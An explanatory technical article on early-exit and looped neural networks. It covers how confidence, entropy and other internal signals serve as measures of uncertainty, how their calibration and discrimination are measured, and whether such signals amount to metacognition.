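# Early-exit and recurrent neural networks that monitor their own uncertainty

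## Networks that can answer early or repeat their layers

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. In most networks, every input goes through every layer, and the answer comes out only at the end. An early-exit network instead has small classifiers at several depths, so it can answer partway through and skip the remaining layers. A looped network repeatedly applies one group of layers, the shared block, to its own output, so the number of steps can vary without any change to the network.

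In both designs, processing a single input produces a series of intermediate states and provisional answers, called a trajectory. The trajectory shows how much probability the network gives its current answer, whether that answer has stopped changing, and how many steps it took to settle. These measurements take little extra computation because the network already computes most of what they require. However, they don't compare the network's answer with the correct one, so a network can finish with a confident, stable answer that is wrong, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

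### An ordinary classifier

Take a network that sorts photographs into three classes: horse, cow and dog. Its last layer produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.66.

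Confidence depends on the top class alone. Entropy takes in the whole list. *DistrEE* (2025), a scheme for running early-exit networks on edge devices, gives the usual formula:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes have equal shares, which for three classes gives 1.10 (with natural logarithms). The example above has an entropy of 0.85, so its probability is still fairly spread out. Predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

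An optimiser trains the network by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the right class $y$. If $p_y$ is 0.66, the loss is about 0.4; if it is 0.10, the loss is about 2.3. Training therefore rewards high probability on right answers, but it does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.66 will be right 66% of the time.

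### Classifiers along the way

To turn this into an early-exit network, cut the stack of layers into $M$ blocks, $B_1$ to $B_M$, and attach a small classifier $C_m$ after each. In the notation that Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026), in *SQUAD*, use for a recent ensemble of such networks, exit $m$ computes

$$f_m(x) = C_m(B_m(\cdots B_1(x)))$$

The exits produce a series of complete answers, $f_1(x)$ to $f_M(x)$, each with its own softmax probabilities. Going from exit 2 to exit 3 requires running only one more block and one more classifier, because the output of block 2 has already been computed. Running separate small, medium and large networks in turn would repeat the early computation each time.

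Suppose that a four-exit network receives a photograph of a horse from an odd angle. With invented numbers, its trajectory might look like this:

| Exit | Horse | Cow | Dog | Answer | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | cow | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | horse | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | horse | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | horse | 0.96 | 0.19 |

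Each row also corresponds to a hidden state, the list of numbers that the block passes to its classifier and to the next block. A rule that stops once confidence passes 0.8 would end the computation at exit 3, so the network would never produce the fourth row. A rule set at 0.4 would stop at exit 1 and return "cow". The stopping rule therefore determines both the answer and how much of the trajectory is available to read.

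All the exits normally train together, on a weighted sum of their losses:

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \, \ell(f_m(x), y)$$

The weights $w_m$ matter because the exits share their early blocks, so a change that helps one exit may hurt another. The two studies that did most to establish the design disagree about how serious this problem is. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added one or two side branches to existing image classifiers and reported that they helped the main network, because the extra losses reduced overfitting and a nearby exit gave the early layers a more direct training signal. In a simplified version of the eight-layer classifier AlexNet, weights of 1.0 on the first branch and 0.3 on the last gave an accuracy 1% higher than equal weights.

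Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, found instead that an early exit can make the final classifier less accurate. When they added a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet, a common deep image classifier, and trained it on small photographs in 100 classes, the final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, with larger drops for earlier exits. They conjecture that the early layers learn features that suit the nearby exit and lose information that later layers need. Accuracy fell much less in DenseNet, where every layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it and can therefore bypass features distorted by the exit. This gives the conjecture some support. Different data and starting points may explain part of the disagreement with Teerapittayanon and colleagues, who began with the weights of an already trained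 network and credit that step with raising accuracy by several per cent.

Huang and colleagues responded by building MSDNet, which has these dense connections. It also computes coarse, whole-image features from the first layer on, because early classifiers do badly without them and an ordinary network develops them only near its end. With both changes, giving all exits equal weight worked well.

Side classifiers are older than BranchyNet. According to Teerapittayanon and colleagues, Szegedy and others put softmax branches in the middle of a network in 2015, but only to regularise its training. Panda, Sengupta and Roy let inputs leave early through linear classifiers, but didn't train those classifiers jointly with the network. BranchyNet combined early exits with joint training to save time and energy. In its version of LeNet, a small digit recogniser, 94% of test images left at the first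 exit, and the network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2% at the chosen settings.

Huang and colleagues had the same purpose and distinguished two situations. In anytime prediction, an answer may be needed at any moment, and the network gives the one from the most recent exit it has reached. In budgeted batch classification, a whole set of images shares a fixed amount of computation, and the system is meant to use little on the easy images and more on the hard ones. In the budgeted setting, their MSDNet matched a 110-layer ResNet on the 100-class photographs with a tenth of the computation.

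Only budgeted classification requires judging each input individually, and this is how uncertainty came into the subject. To use less computation on easy images, the network needs a number that separates them from hard ones as it runs. BranchyNet used entropy and MSDNet used the highest softmax probability, both of which were already available at every exit. Teerapittayanon and colleagues also suggested training a small additional network to predict from an exit's softmax output whether its answer was right, but left that for future work.

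### One block, applied repeatedly

A looped network replaces the stack of different blocks with a single block $f$. It starts from an initial state $z_0$, often all zeros, and repeats

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x)$$

A small output layer can decode any state $z_t$ into an answer $y_t$. Every iteration of $f$ uses the same parameters, so a four-layer block applied twenty times takes as much computation as eighty layers but has the parameters of only four. Looping reduces computation only if the network also stops early.

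A network's designer can choose whether the repeated block receives the input $x$ again at every iteration, which is known as input injection or recall. In the simpler version, without injection, the network encodes the input once, as $z_0$, and then repeats $z_{t+1} = f(z_t)$. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, explain why injection matters for a network that settles. One of their examples is the rule $z_{t+1} = (z_t + 1)/2$, which halves the distance to 1 at every step and so approaches 1 from any starting point. If the input is used only as the starting point, an input of 5 gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, and an input of 50 also approaches 1, so the final state doesn't depend on the input. If the rule itself includes the input, as in $z_{t+1} = (z_t + x)/2$, then with an input of 5 and a start at zero the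 states are 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, approaching 5. A network without injection can give different answers to different inputs only if its result continues to depend on where it started, and then nothing corrects errors that enter the state.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, compared networks with and without injection on problems that need more steps as they grow. In one task, the network reads a string of bits and must output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations and tested on 512-bit strings. Those with injection solved more than 97% of the longer strings after about 200 iterations, while those that saw the string only at the start solved at most a few. In another task, networks trained on 9×9 mazes were tested on 59×59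 mazes, and again every network without injection failed.

Their best networks also used a training routine that starts from partly finished solutions. On the bit strings, this roughly halved the number of iterations needed without changing the final accuracy, and on the mazes it raised accuracy from 83% to 97%. Injection was thus the essential part in both tasks. In another experiment, they ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations and then put its state into a run on a different maze. With injection, the state moved back to a solution of the second maze. Without it, the network had only the first maze's state to work from.

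A small puzzle shows what the trajectory of a looped network contains. In this miniature Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 corner block must hold the digits 1 to 4 once each:

```
_ 2 _ 4
3 _ 1 _
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

In reading order, the right digits for the blanks are 1, 3, 4, 2. Four iterations, again with invented numbers, might run as follows:

| Iteration | Digits in the blanks | Rows, columns and blocks that break the rule | Lowest confidence in any blank | Change in state |
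|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.2 |

The answer stops changing at iteration 3, but the network's internal state keeps changing and its confidence keeps rising. "Settled" can therefore mean that the answer has stopped changing or that the state has. The horse example has no equivalent of the third column, which is possible here because anyone can check a Sudoku against its rules without knowing the solution.

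*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a puzzle-solving network of the same name with two blocks. One block updates a fast state several times each time the other updates a slow state. Wang and colleagues decoded the network's intermediate states into grids. The network seemed to mark several routes at once in mazes and then remove the bad ones, and to try digits and backtrack in Sudoku. These impressions come from individual pictures, and Wang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

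Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, interprets the two states more simply. The slow state is the current answer, $y$, and the fast state is working material, $z$, that does not itself decode into a solution. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, erased and swapped states to test which one held the solution. On Sudoku, it was mainly the slow state. Erasing that state at the first step lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and erasing it at the last step lowered it by 26. On mazes, the intermediate route was mainly in the fast state, and most of the solution was in place after the first update. A decoded answer can therefore miss part of what the network has computed, and how much it misses depends on the task.

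Rodrigues and Kang also measured how much repeating layers helps. On 500 very hard Sudokus, two looped networks of about 27 million parameters solved 51.4% and 48.4%, while a one-pass network of the same size never solved more than 0.4%. The looped networks' scores come from the best of several training checkpoints. At other checkpoints they scored as low as 25.4% and 9.6%, still well above the one-pass network.

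Whether a network's intermediate answers are worth reading depends on how it was trained. An early-exit network has a loss at every exit, while a looped network may have one at every iteration or only at the last. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of looped language models, describes both kinds of looped network. Huginn is trained only on its final output, with no constraint on the earlier states, whereas Ouro is trained on its predictions at every depth. The survey also reports an experiment that varied the first exit's loss weight in a language model with two loops. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the first exit's average score from 42.1% to 46.0% and slightly improved the final exit's score. At a weight of 0.30, the first exit reached 48.5%, but the final exit fell from 52.6% to 52.2%.

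### Four families and their purposes

Multi-exit image classifiers date from BranchyNet and MSDNet, and the idea has since spread to language and reasoning models (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*). Equilibrium models, which began with Bai, Kolter and Koltun's *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), use an equation solver to look directly for a state that another iteration would leave unchanged. The small recursive puzzle solvers include the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (June 2025), with 27 million parameters, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (October 2025), with at most 7 million. Looped language models go back to the Universal Transformer (2019) and ALBERT (2020), and recent examples are Huginn (2025) and Ouro.

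Only the first family began as a way to save computation. Bai and colleagues wanted to save memory, and they cut its use by up to 88% while needing about as much computation as existing models. The puzzle solvers and looped language models use repetition to get more depth from few parameters. Every family still needed a way to decide when to stop, and the signals came from those stopping methods. An equilibrium solver stops when the remaining change in the state falls below a tolerance. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a halting gate trained with a reward of 1 if the answer at that point is right and 0 if it is wrong. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the gate was used only to shorten training, where it cut the average on hard Sudokus to fewer than two steps per puzzle, and the model ran all 16 steps at test time.

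## When an internal signal counts as a measure of uncertainty

A stopping rule needs only a number and a threshold. Calling that number a measure of uncertainty is a stronger claim, because it implies that the number correlates with the chance of error. Saying that the network monitors itself is stronger still. Psychologists call a system's assessment and regulation of its own thinking metacognition, and divide it into monitoring (judging how well a task is going) and control (acting on that judgement). *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, finds no clear definition of the term for such models but keeps this division.

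Monitoring and control both need a cue, which is an internal quantity that varies with whether the answer is right. For people, the time taken to answer can be a cue. In an early-exit network, the confidence at an exit is a candidate. The network monitors its uncertainty if a readout turns that confidence into an estimated chance of being right, and it has control if a rule uses the estimate to decide whether to stop, continue or abstain. If nothing uses the confidence, the network may have a cue without monitoring or control.

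### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it could equally well show a horse or a cow, however much anyone learns about either animal. If the photograph is sharp but shows a breed that never appeared in training, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from gaps in what the network has learned. More training examples should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

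The usual way to separate them is to compare several versions of a model, for example copies trained from different starting points. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one version and $H$ for entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

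Suppose two versions of a network both give horse and cow a probability of 0.5 each on the blurred photograph. The entropy of their average is 0.69, and so is each version's own entropy, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty. On the unfamiliar breed, one version gives horse a probability of 1 and the other gives cow a probability of 1. Their average is again 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69, but each version's own entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Either version alone would give its answer with a confidence of 1. Early-exit and looped networks normally run as a single version, so the final softmax alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers represent uncertainty, quotes an earlier conclusion that softmax entropy reliably captures only the aleatoric kind.

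In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have given the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" too many meanings. With limited training data, the two terms on the right of the equation only estimate how much uncertainty would remain and how much would disappear with unlimited data, and the estimates can be far off. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that the equation's epistemic term need not shrink at all with more data. The construction resembles a coin that has already landed under a cup. The outcome is fixed, and more photographs of the cup won't reveal it, but lifting the cup will.

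Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's own probabilities. For a squared-error loss this is the variance, and for a logarithmic loss it is the entropy. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best action is to choose the most probable class, and the expected loss is one minus the confidence. Confidence is thus a legitimate measure of uncertainty for a user who cares only about whether the answer is right. But the model's probabilities may not match reality, and checking them requires labelled examples.

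### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can match reality in two separate ways. It is calibrated if, among answers given with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures failures of calibration by sorting $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

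Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Type-2 AUROC measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher signal, counting ties as half. The name comes from signal detection theory, where a type-1 judgement is about the world and a type-2 judgement is about whether a type-1 judgement was right.

Suppose a network gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, which makes 21 pairs. Three possible signals behave as follows:

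| Signal on the 7 right answers | Signal on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.277 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |

The constant signal is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish errors from correct answers, since all 21 pairs are ties. The signal in the middle row separates them perfectly, but it gives each of the three wrong answers a 0.90 chance of being right. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277 with one group for each value, but 0.263 with a single group for everything from 0.90 to 1.00, so ECE depends partly on the grouping.

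The bottom row is the middle row with its values relabelled. Anyone with enough labelled examples can repair calibration this way, but relabelling cannot make a constant signal rank answers. The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one fitted number before the softmax. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) needed a divisor of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which left an ECE of 0.046. With two classes, the division never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. With more classes it occasionally can, but the effect on type-2 AUROC is usually negligible.

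Real classifiers show the same separation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested four image networks on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, the average ECE was about 0.01 and confidence had a type-2 AUROC of 0.883. On STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, calibration was worse, with an ECE of about 0.04, but the AUROC was higher, at 0.950.

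Type-2 AUROC has its own weakness, since it rises when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why with the signal-detection model of a two-way choice. Each input yields a single number as evidence, drawn from one of two equally wide bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime"). An observer who answers according to the nearer centre is right 69% of the time if $d'$ is 1 and 84% of the time if it is 2. If both observers base their confidence on how far the evidence lies from the midpoint between the centres, which is the best they can do, their type-2 AUROCs are about 0.66 and 0.80. Both use all the evidence available, so the difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the task.

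Meta-$d'$ corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives a measure of efficiency. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence behind the answers has been lost on the way to the confidence ratings. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence ratings draw on evidence that the answers did not use.

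Type-2 AUROC is enough for comparing two readouts on the same answers from the same network, because the difficulty is the same for both. Different exits of a network have different accuracies, so a later exit may have a higher AUROC only because it makes fewer mistakes. Meta-$d'$ could in principle account for the difference in accuracy, but it assumes a two-way choice and a particular distribution of the evidence. Liu and colleagues note that such methods do not extend easily to open-ended answers.

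### Four premises for calling a signal metacognitive

The argument that a network's internal signal is metacognitive needs four premises:

1. The signal differs between right and wrong answers.
2. A readout can obtain it without knowing the right answer.
3. It adds something to the final softmax.
4. The system uses it.

Internal signals that differ somewhat between right and wrong answers are easy to find. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of a ten-class image classifier, measured how far each image's internal features lay from the typical features of the class the network chose. The average distance was 0.558 for right answers and 0.714 for wrong ones, but distance was worse than plain confidence at ranking the errors.

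A signal can also separate right from wrong answers well on average and still miss consistent, confident errors, which are the ones a user most needs to catch. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on unseen topics from 0.04 to 0.73. But for one model on medical questions, the trained signal correlated more strongly with how concentrated the model's answers were (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81), so it was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, the signal's correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

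A network's confidence, the change in its state and the number of steps it takes can all be measured without knowing the right answer. Fitting a temperature, training a probe or choosing a threshold uses labelled examples, and the resulting measure is reliable only to the extent that new examples resemble them. Kalita and Singh's work on retinal scans illustrates the risk. In the training data 47% of the scans were normal, while in the test data all four classes were equally common. The four image networks were right on only 62% to 65% of the test scans. Yet when Kalita and Singh altered each scan slightly, for example by blurring it or adding faint noise, over 90% of the answers on average stayed the same, so many answers were stable but wrong. Correcting for the different mix of classes closed only about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

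Whether a signal adds anything to the final softmax is the most demanding test, and many studies of internal signals leave it out. A finished network has its softmax probabilities for free, so a second signal that contains the same information is redundant for judging the answer. (It can still be useful for stopping early, when there is no final softmax yet.) Kalita and Singh state the condition formally for stability under small changes to the image, and their reasoning carries over to other signals. Let $a$ be the final logits, $S$ the extra signal, and $Z = 1$ if the answer is right. If

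$$P(Z = 1 \mid a, S) = P(Z = 1 \mid a)$$

then no score built from $a$ and $S$ together can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from $a$ alone. That best score may use all the logits. A signal that beats the top probability might therefore only be making better use of the output, without adding anything new.

We can test whether a trajectory adds information by comparing inputs with the same final output. For example, a network might assign 0.96 to "horse" at the last exit for two photographs. It predicted "horse" at every exit for the first, but switched from "cow" to "horse" at the last exit for the second. The trajectory adds information only if the network is wrong more often on photographs like the second than on others with the same final output.

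Kalita and Singh's own signal mostly failed the test. It combined the share of answers that stayed the same under six mild changes to an image with the size of the shifts in confidence. Across the four networks and four datasets, this score had an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for the top softmax probability, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Adding answer stability to a model that already had the top probability and the gap between the two highest logits changed the AUROC by 0.001. A network rarely changes its answer on an image when the top two logits are far apart, so stability largely repeats the information in the gap. Their consistency signals did better where something had distorted the confidence itself. Under one kind of deliberate attack on the image, they separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability, which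 is worse than chance.

Other internal signals have done no better. In *ShiftGuard*, adding feature distance to confidence and entropy made error detection worse. In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, Cacioli (2026) got 0.766 from an energy-based signal and 0.871 from the softmax of the same small network.

Some evidence from language models suggests that the internal state can hold information the output lacks. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model's activations just after its answer could predict which errors the model would manage to correct. A combination of outward signals, including the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence, did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.475. But telling fixable errors from unfixable ones is a different task from telling right answers from wrong ones. On the second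 task, Kumaran and colleagues found no advantage for the internal signal in the open model Gemma 3 27B, where a probe on the activations just before the answer reached 0.59 and ordinary confidence reached 0.62.

The last premise, that the system uses the signal, is true by design in an early-exit network with a confidence threshold, but it has to be tested in a language model. Kumaran and colleagues first recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. The model abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did.

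To test for a causal effect, they computed the average difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in those activations drives abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. They had defined high and low confidence by the gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so the shift may have worked partly by changing the model's preference for the abstain option.

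They also found that, in all four models they tested, a model's stated confidence helped to predict when it would abstain, even after controlling for its output probabilities. Yet stated confidence was a worse guide than output probabilities to whether the answer was right. How much a system relies on a signal therefore has to be assessed separately from how good the signal is.

### Whether a threshold on confidence is metacognition

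Even if a network meets all four premises, some researchers would deny that it monitors itself, based on an objection from work on animals. In a typical experiment, a monkey can decline a difficult trial, and many psychologists take declining as a sign that it senses its own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a first-order estimate of risk explains this behaviour better. The animal needs to represent only that the bet is poor, and nothing about its own mind. Defenders of the metacognitive reading reply that monkeys still decline hard trials when the experiment removes the rewards and visual cues that could have taught them which bets are poor.

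The sceptical argument applies directly to a network that runs another block whenever its top probability is below 0.8. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) distinguishes first-order representations, which are about the world, from higher-order ones, which are about other representations, for example how noisy they are. Cross-entropy training fits a softmax to the labels of photographs, so a probability of 0.96 for "horse" is most naturally read as a first-order representation of the photograph.

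The history of the word "metacognition" offers an argument for calling the threshold metacognitive. Proust (2019) traces the word to Joseph Hart's 1960s studies of how people monitor their memory, and distinguishes metacognition from metarepresentation, which is thought about the content of a thought. If metacognition means monitoring and regulating a process, a network can do it without representing itself as a thinker.

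Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, make part of this dispute measurable. In their first-order model, the same internal evidence produces both the answer and the confidence. Confidence in a two-way choice then cannot fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the answer. Such a system can be unsure, but it cannot detect its own errors. In their second-order model, confidence comes from a separate but related sample of evidence and from the answer given. Confidence can then fall below 0.5, so the system can detect its own errors. A post-decisional model, in which more evidence arrives after the answer, lies between the two.

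By this standard, a threshold on the final softmax is first-order, because the answer is by definition the class with the highest probability, and with $K$ classes that probability cannot be lower than $1/K$. A halting gate like that of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a better candidate for second-order processing, since it is trained to predict whether the network's own answer is right. This training target does not by itself establish second-order processing, though. Yax and colleagues also trained their models to predict their own accuracy, but on topics outside the training data, the predictions mostly measured how concentrated the models' answers were.

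A network's trajectory across exits can also reveal an error. In the invented horse example, exit 1 answered "cow" with a confidence of 0.45, and by exit 4 the probability of "cow" had fallen to 0.03. The post-decisional model allows this kind of reversal, but the first-order model does not. A network could catch more errors this way if the later evidence were more independent of the earlier evidence. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, error detection disappears as the two samples of evidence become identical. The exits of a network all build on the same early blocks, so their evidence is partly shared.

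## Confidence read at an intermediate exit

The usual stopping rule for an early-exit network needs one number from each exit. The designer fixes a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network stops at the first exit $m$ whose highest class probability exceeds it:

$$\max_k f^m_k(x) > \tau$$

Here $f^m_k(x)$ is the probability that exit $m$ gives to class $k$. If no exit passes the threshold, the network uses the last exit's prediction. Raising the threshold generally improves accuracy but requires more computation.

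BranchyNet's variant stops when the entropy falls below a threshold. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) uses the margin, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and stops when it is large. The three measures can disagree, as they do on two four-class predictions from a worked example by Kubaty and colleagues:

| Prediction | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
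| (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.33 |

Confidence and entropy both favour stopping on the upper prediction, while the margin favours the lower one because its top class has a clearer lead. The choice of measure seems to matter little in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, attached an exit halfway up a small language model and compared the three measures at equal rates of early stopping. The share of acceptable early answers differed by only about two percentage points.

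Designers set the threshold on held-out data. In a common method, which goes back to MSDNet, they choose what share of inputs should leave at each exit, then set each exit's threshold to produce that share. The shares might halve from one exit to the next, which for four exits means 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. With this method, only the order of the confidences at an exit affects which inputs leave. Halving every confidence would also halve the threshold, and the same inputs would leave.

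### Why exits are overconfident

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability assigned to the correct class rises, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. A large network's confidence on the training images can therefore approach 1 without the network becoming equally accurate on new images. Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18 in MSDNets trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs, the ECE was only 0.02 to 0.05. They attribute the higher error to overfitting. Results from a third dataset support this explanation, since the same ImageNet designs had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.18 when trained on the roughly 25,600 photographs of Caltech-256.

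Overconfidence is especially harmful at an early exit, because the network returns a confident wrong answer before a later block can correct it. The exit rule also selects for such answers, since it accepts the inputs with the highest confidence, including those whose confidence happens to be too high, and each exit adds another chance that a hard image will pass.

*SpecBound* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, whose shallow layers sometimes give high probability to a wrong next token (a word or part of a word). Its remedy is a temperature that is higher in shallower layers. At layer $\ell$ of $L$,

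$$T_\ell = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the temperature is 1.75 a quarter of the way up and 1 at the top. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which normally give a confidence of 0.66, give 0.53 at a temperature of 1.75.

However, shallowness alone does not make a classifier overconfident. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) trained image classifiers of four depths. On images with added fog, noise or blur, the deepest had an ECE of 0.43 and the other three had 0.25 to 0.28. Fog lowered average confidence by 30% in the shallowest network and 11% in the deepest, but random noise lowered it by 7% and 13%, respectively. These were separate networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about the exits of a single network.

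Gambella and colleagues measured calibration at individual exits in the ensemble described below. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.008 at the first exit, 0.065 at the second and 0.215 at the last. The last exit receives only inputs that did not meet the stopping rule earlier, so its ECE partly reflects how hard those inputs are. An exit's calibration therefore depends on both its depth and the inputs that reach it.

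### A repair in two parts

Meronen and colleagues repair an already trained network without retraining it. They first estimate how uncertain each exit's last layer is, and then average the exits' answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network. At each exit, the last layer multiplies a list of features $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the logits. Ordinary training has found a single best value of $W$.
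2. Replace that value with a bell-shaped distribution centred on it. This is the Laplace approximation. The curvature of the training loss sets the width: where the loss rises steeply, the data pin the weights down and the distribution is narrow, and where it is flat, many other weights would fit almost as well.
3. For a new image, turn the spread of the weights into a spread of the logits:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(W^\top \phi,\; (\phi^\top V \phi)\,U\big)$$

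4. Draw a number of logit lists from this distribution, for example 50, apply a temperature and the softmax to each, and average the resulting probabilities.
5. Average the result with those of all earlier exits.

The matrices $U$ and $V$ come from the curvature in step 2. The scalar $\phi^\top V \phi$ is large when the image's features point in a direction that the training data constrained poorly. A search on validation data picks the temperature for each exit and a setting that controls how widely the weights may vary.

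Step 4 lowers confidence most on images where the predicted logits vary widely across plausible weights. Suppose the trained weights give horse a lead of 3 over cow in the logits for two images, which means a confidence of 0.95 in each. If plausible weights put the lead at 2 or 4 for the first image, its average confidence is 0.93. If they put it at −1 or 7 for the second, its average confidence is 0.63. This captures some epistemic uncertainty, but only that of the last layer. If the earlier blocks give an unfamiliar animal the features of a horse, the repaired exit will still have high confidence.

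In step 5, each exit's weight $w_m$ is the amount of computation needed to reach it:

$$p^{\text{ens}}_k = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\, p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m}$$

In the invented horse example, the first three exits gave horse 0.30, 0.48 and 0.85. If they use 1, 2 and 3 units of computation, and the average weights them by those amounts, the average at exit 3 is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.8, the network would stop at exit 3 without averaging but not with it. The averaged network therefore needs new thresholds, which Meronen and colleagues set on validation data.

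They tested networks of three sizes on each dataset. These results, for the smallest and largest, are averages over a range of computing budgets:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small | 69.3% | 69.8% | 0.182 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 75.4% | 76.3% | 0.178 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet, small | 68.2% | 68.3% | 0.019 | 0.052 |
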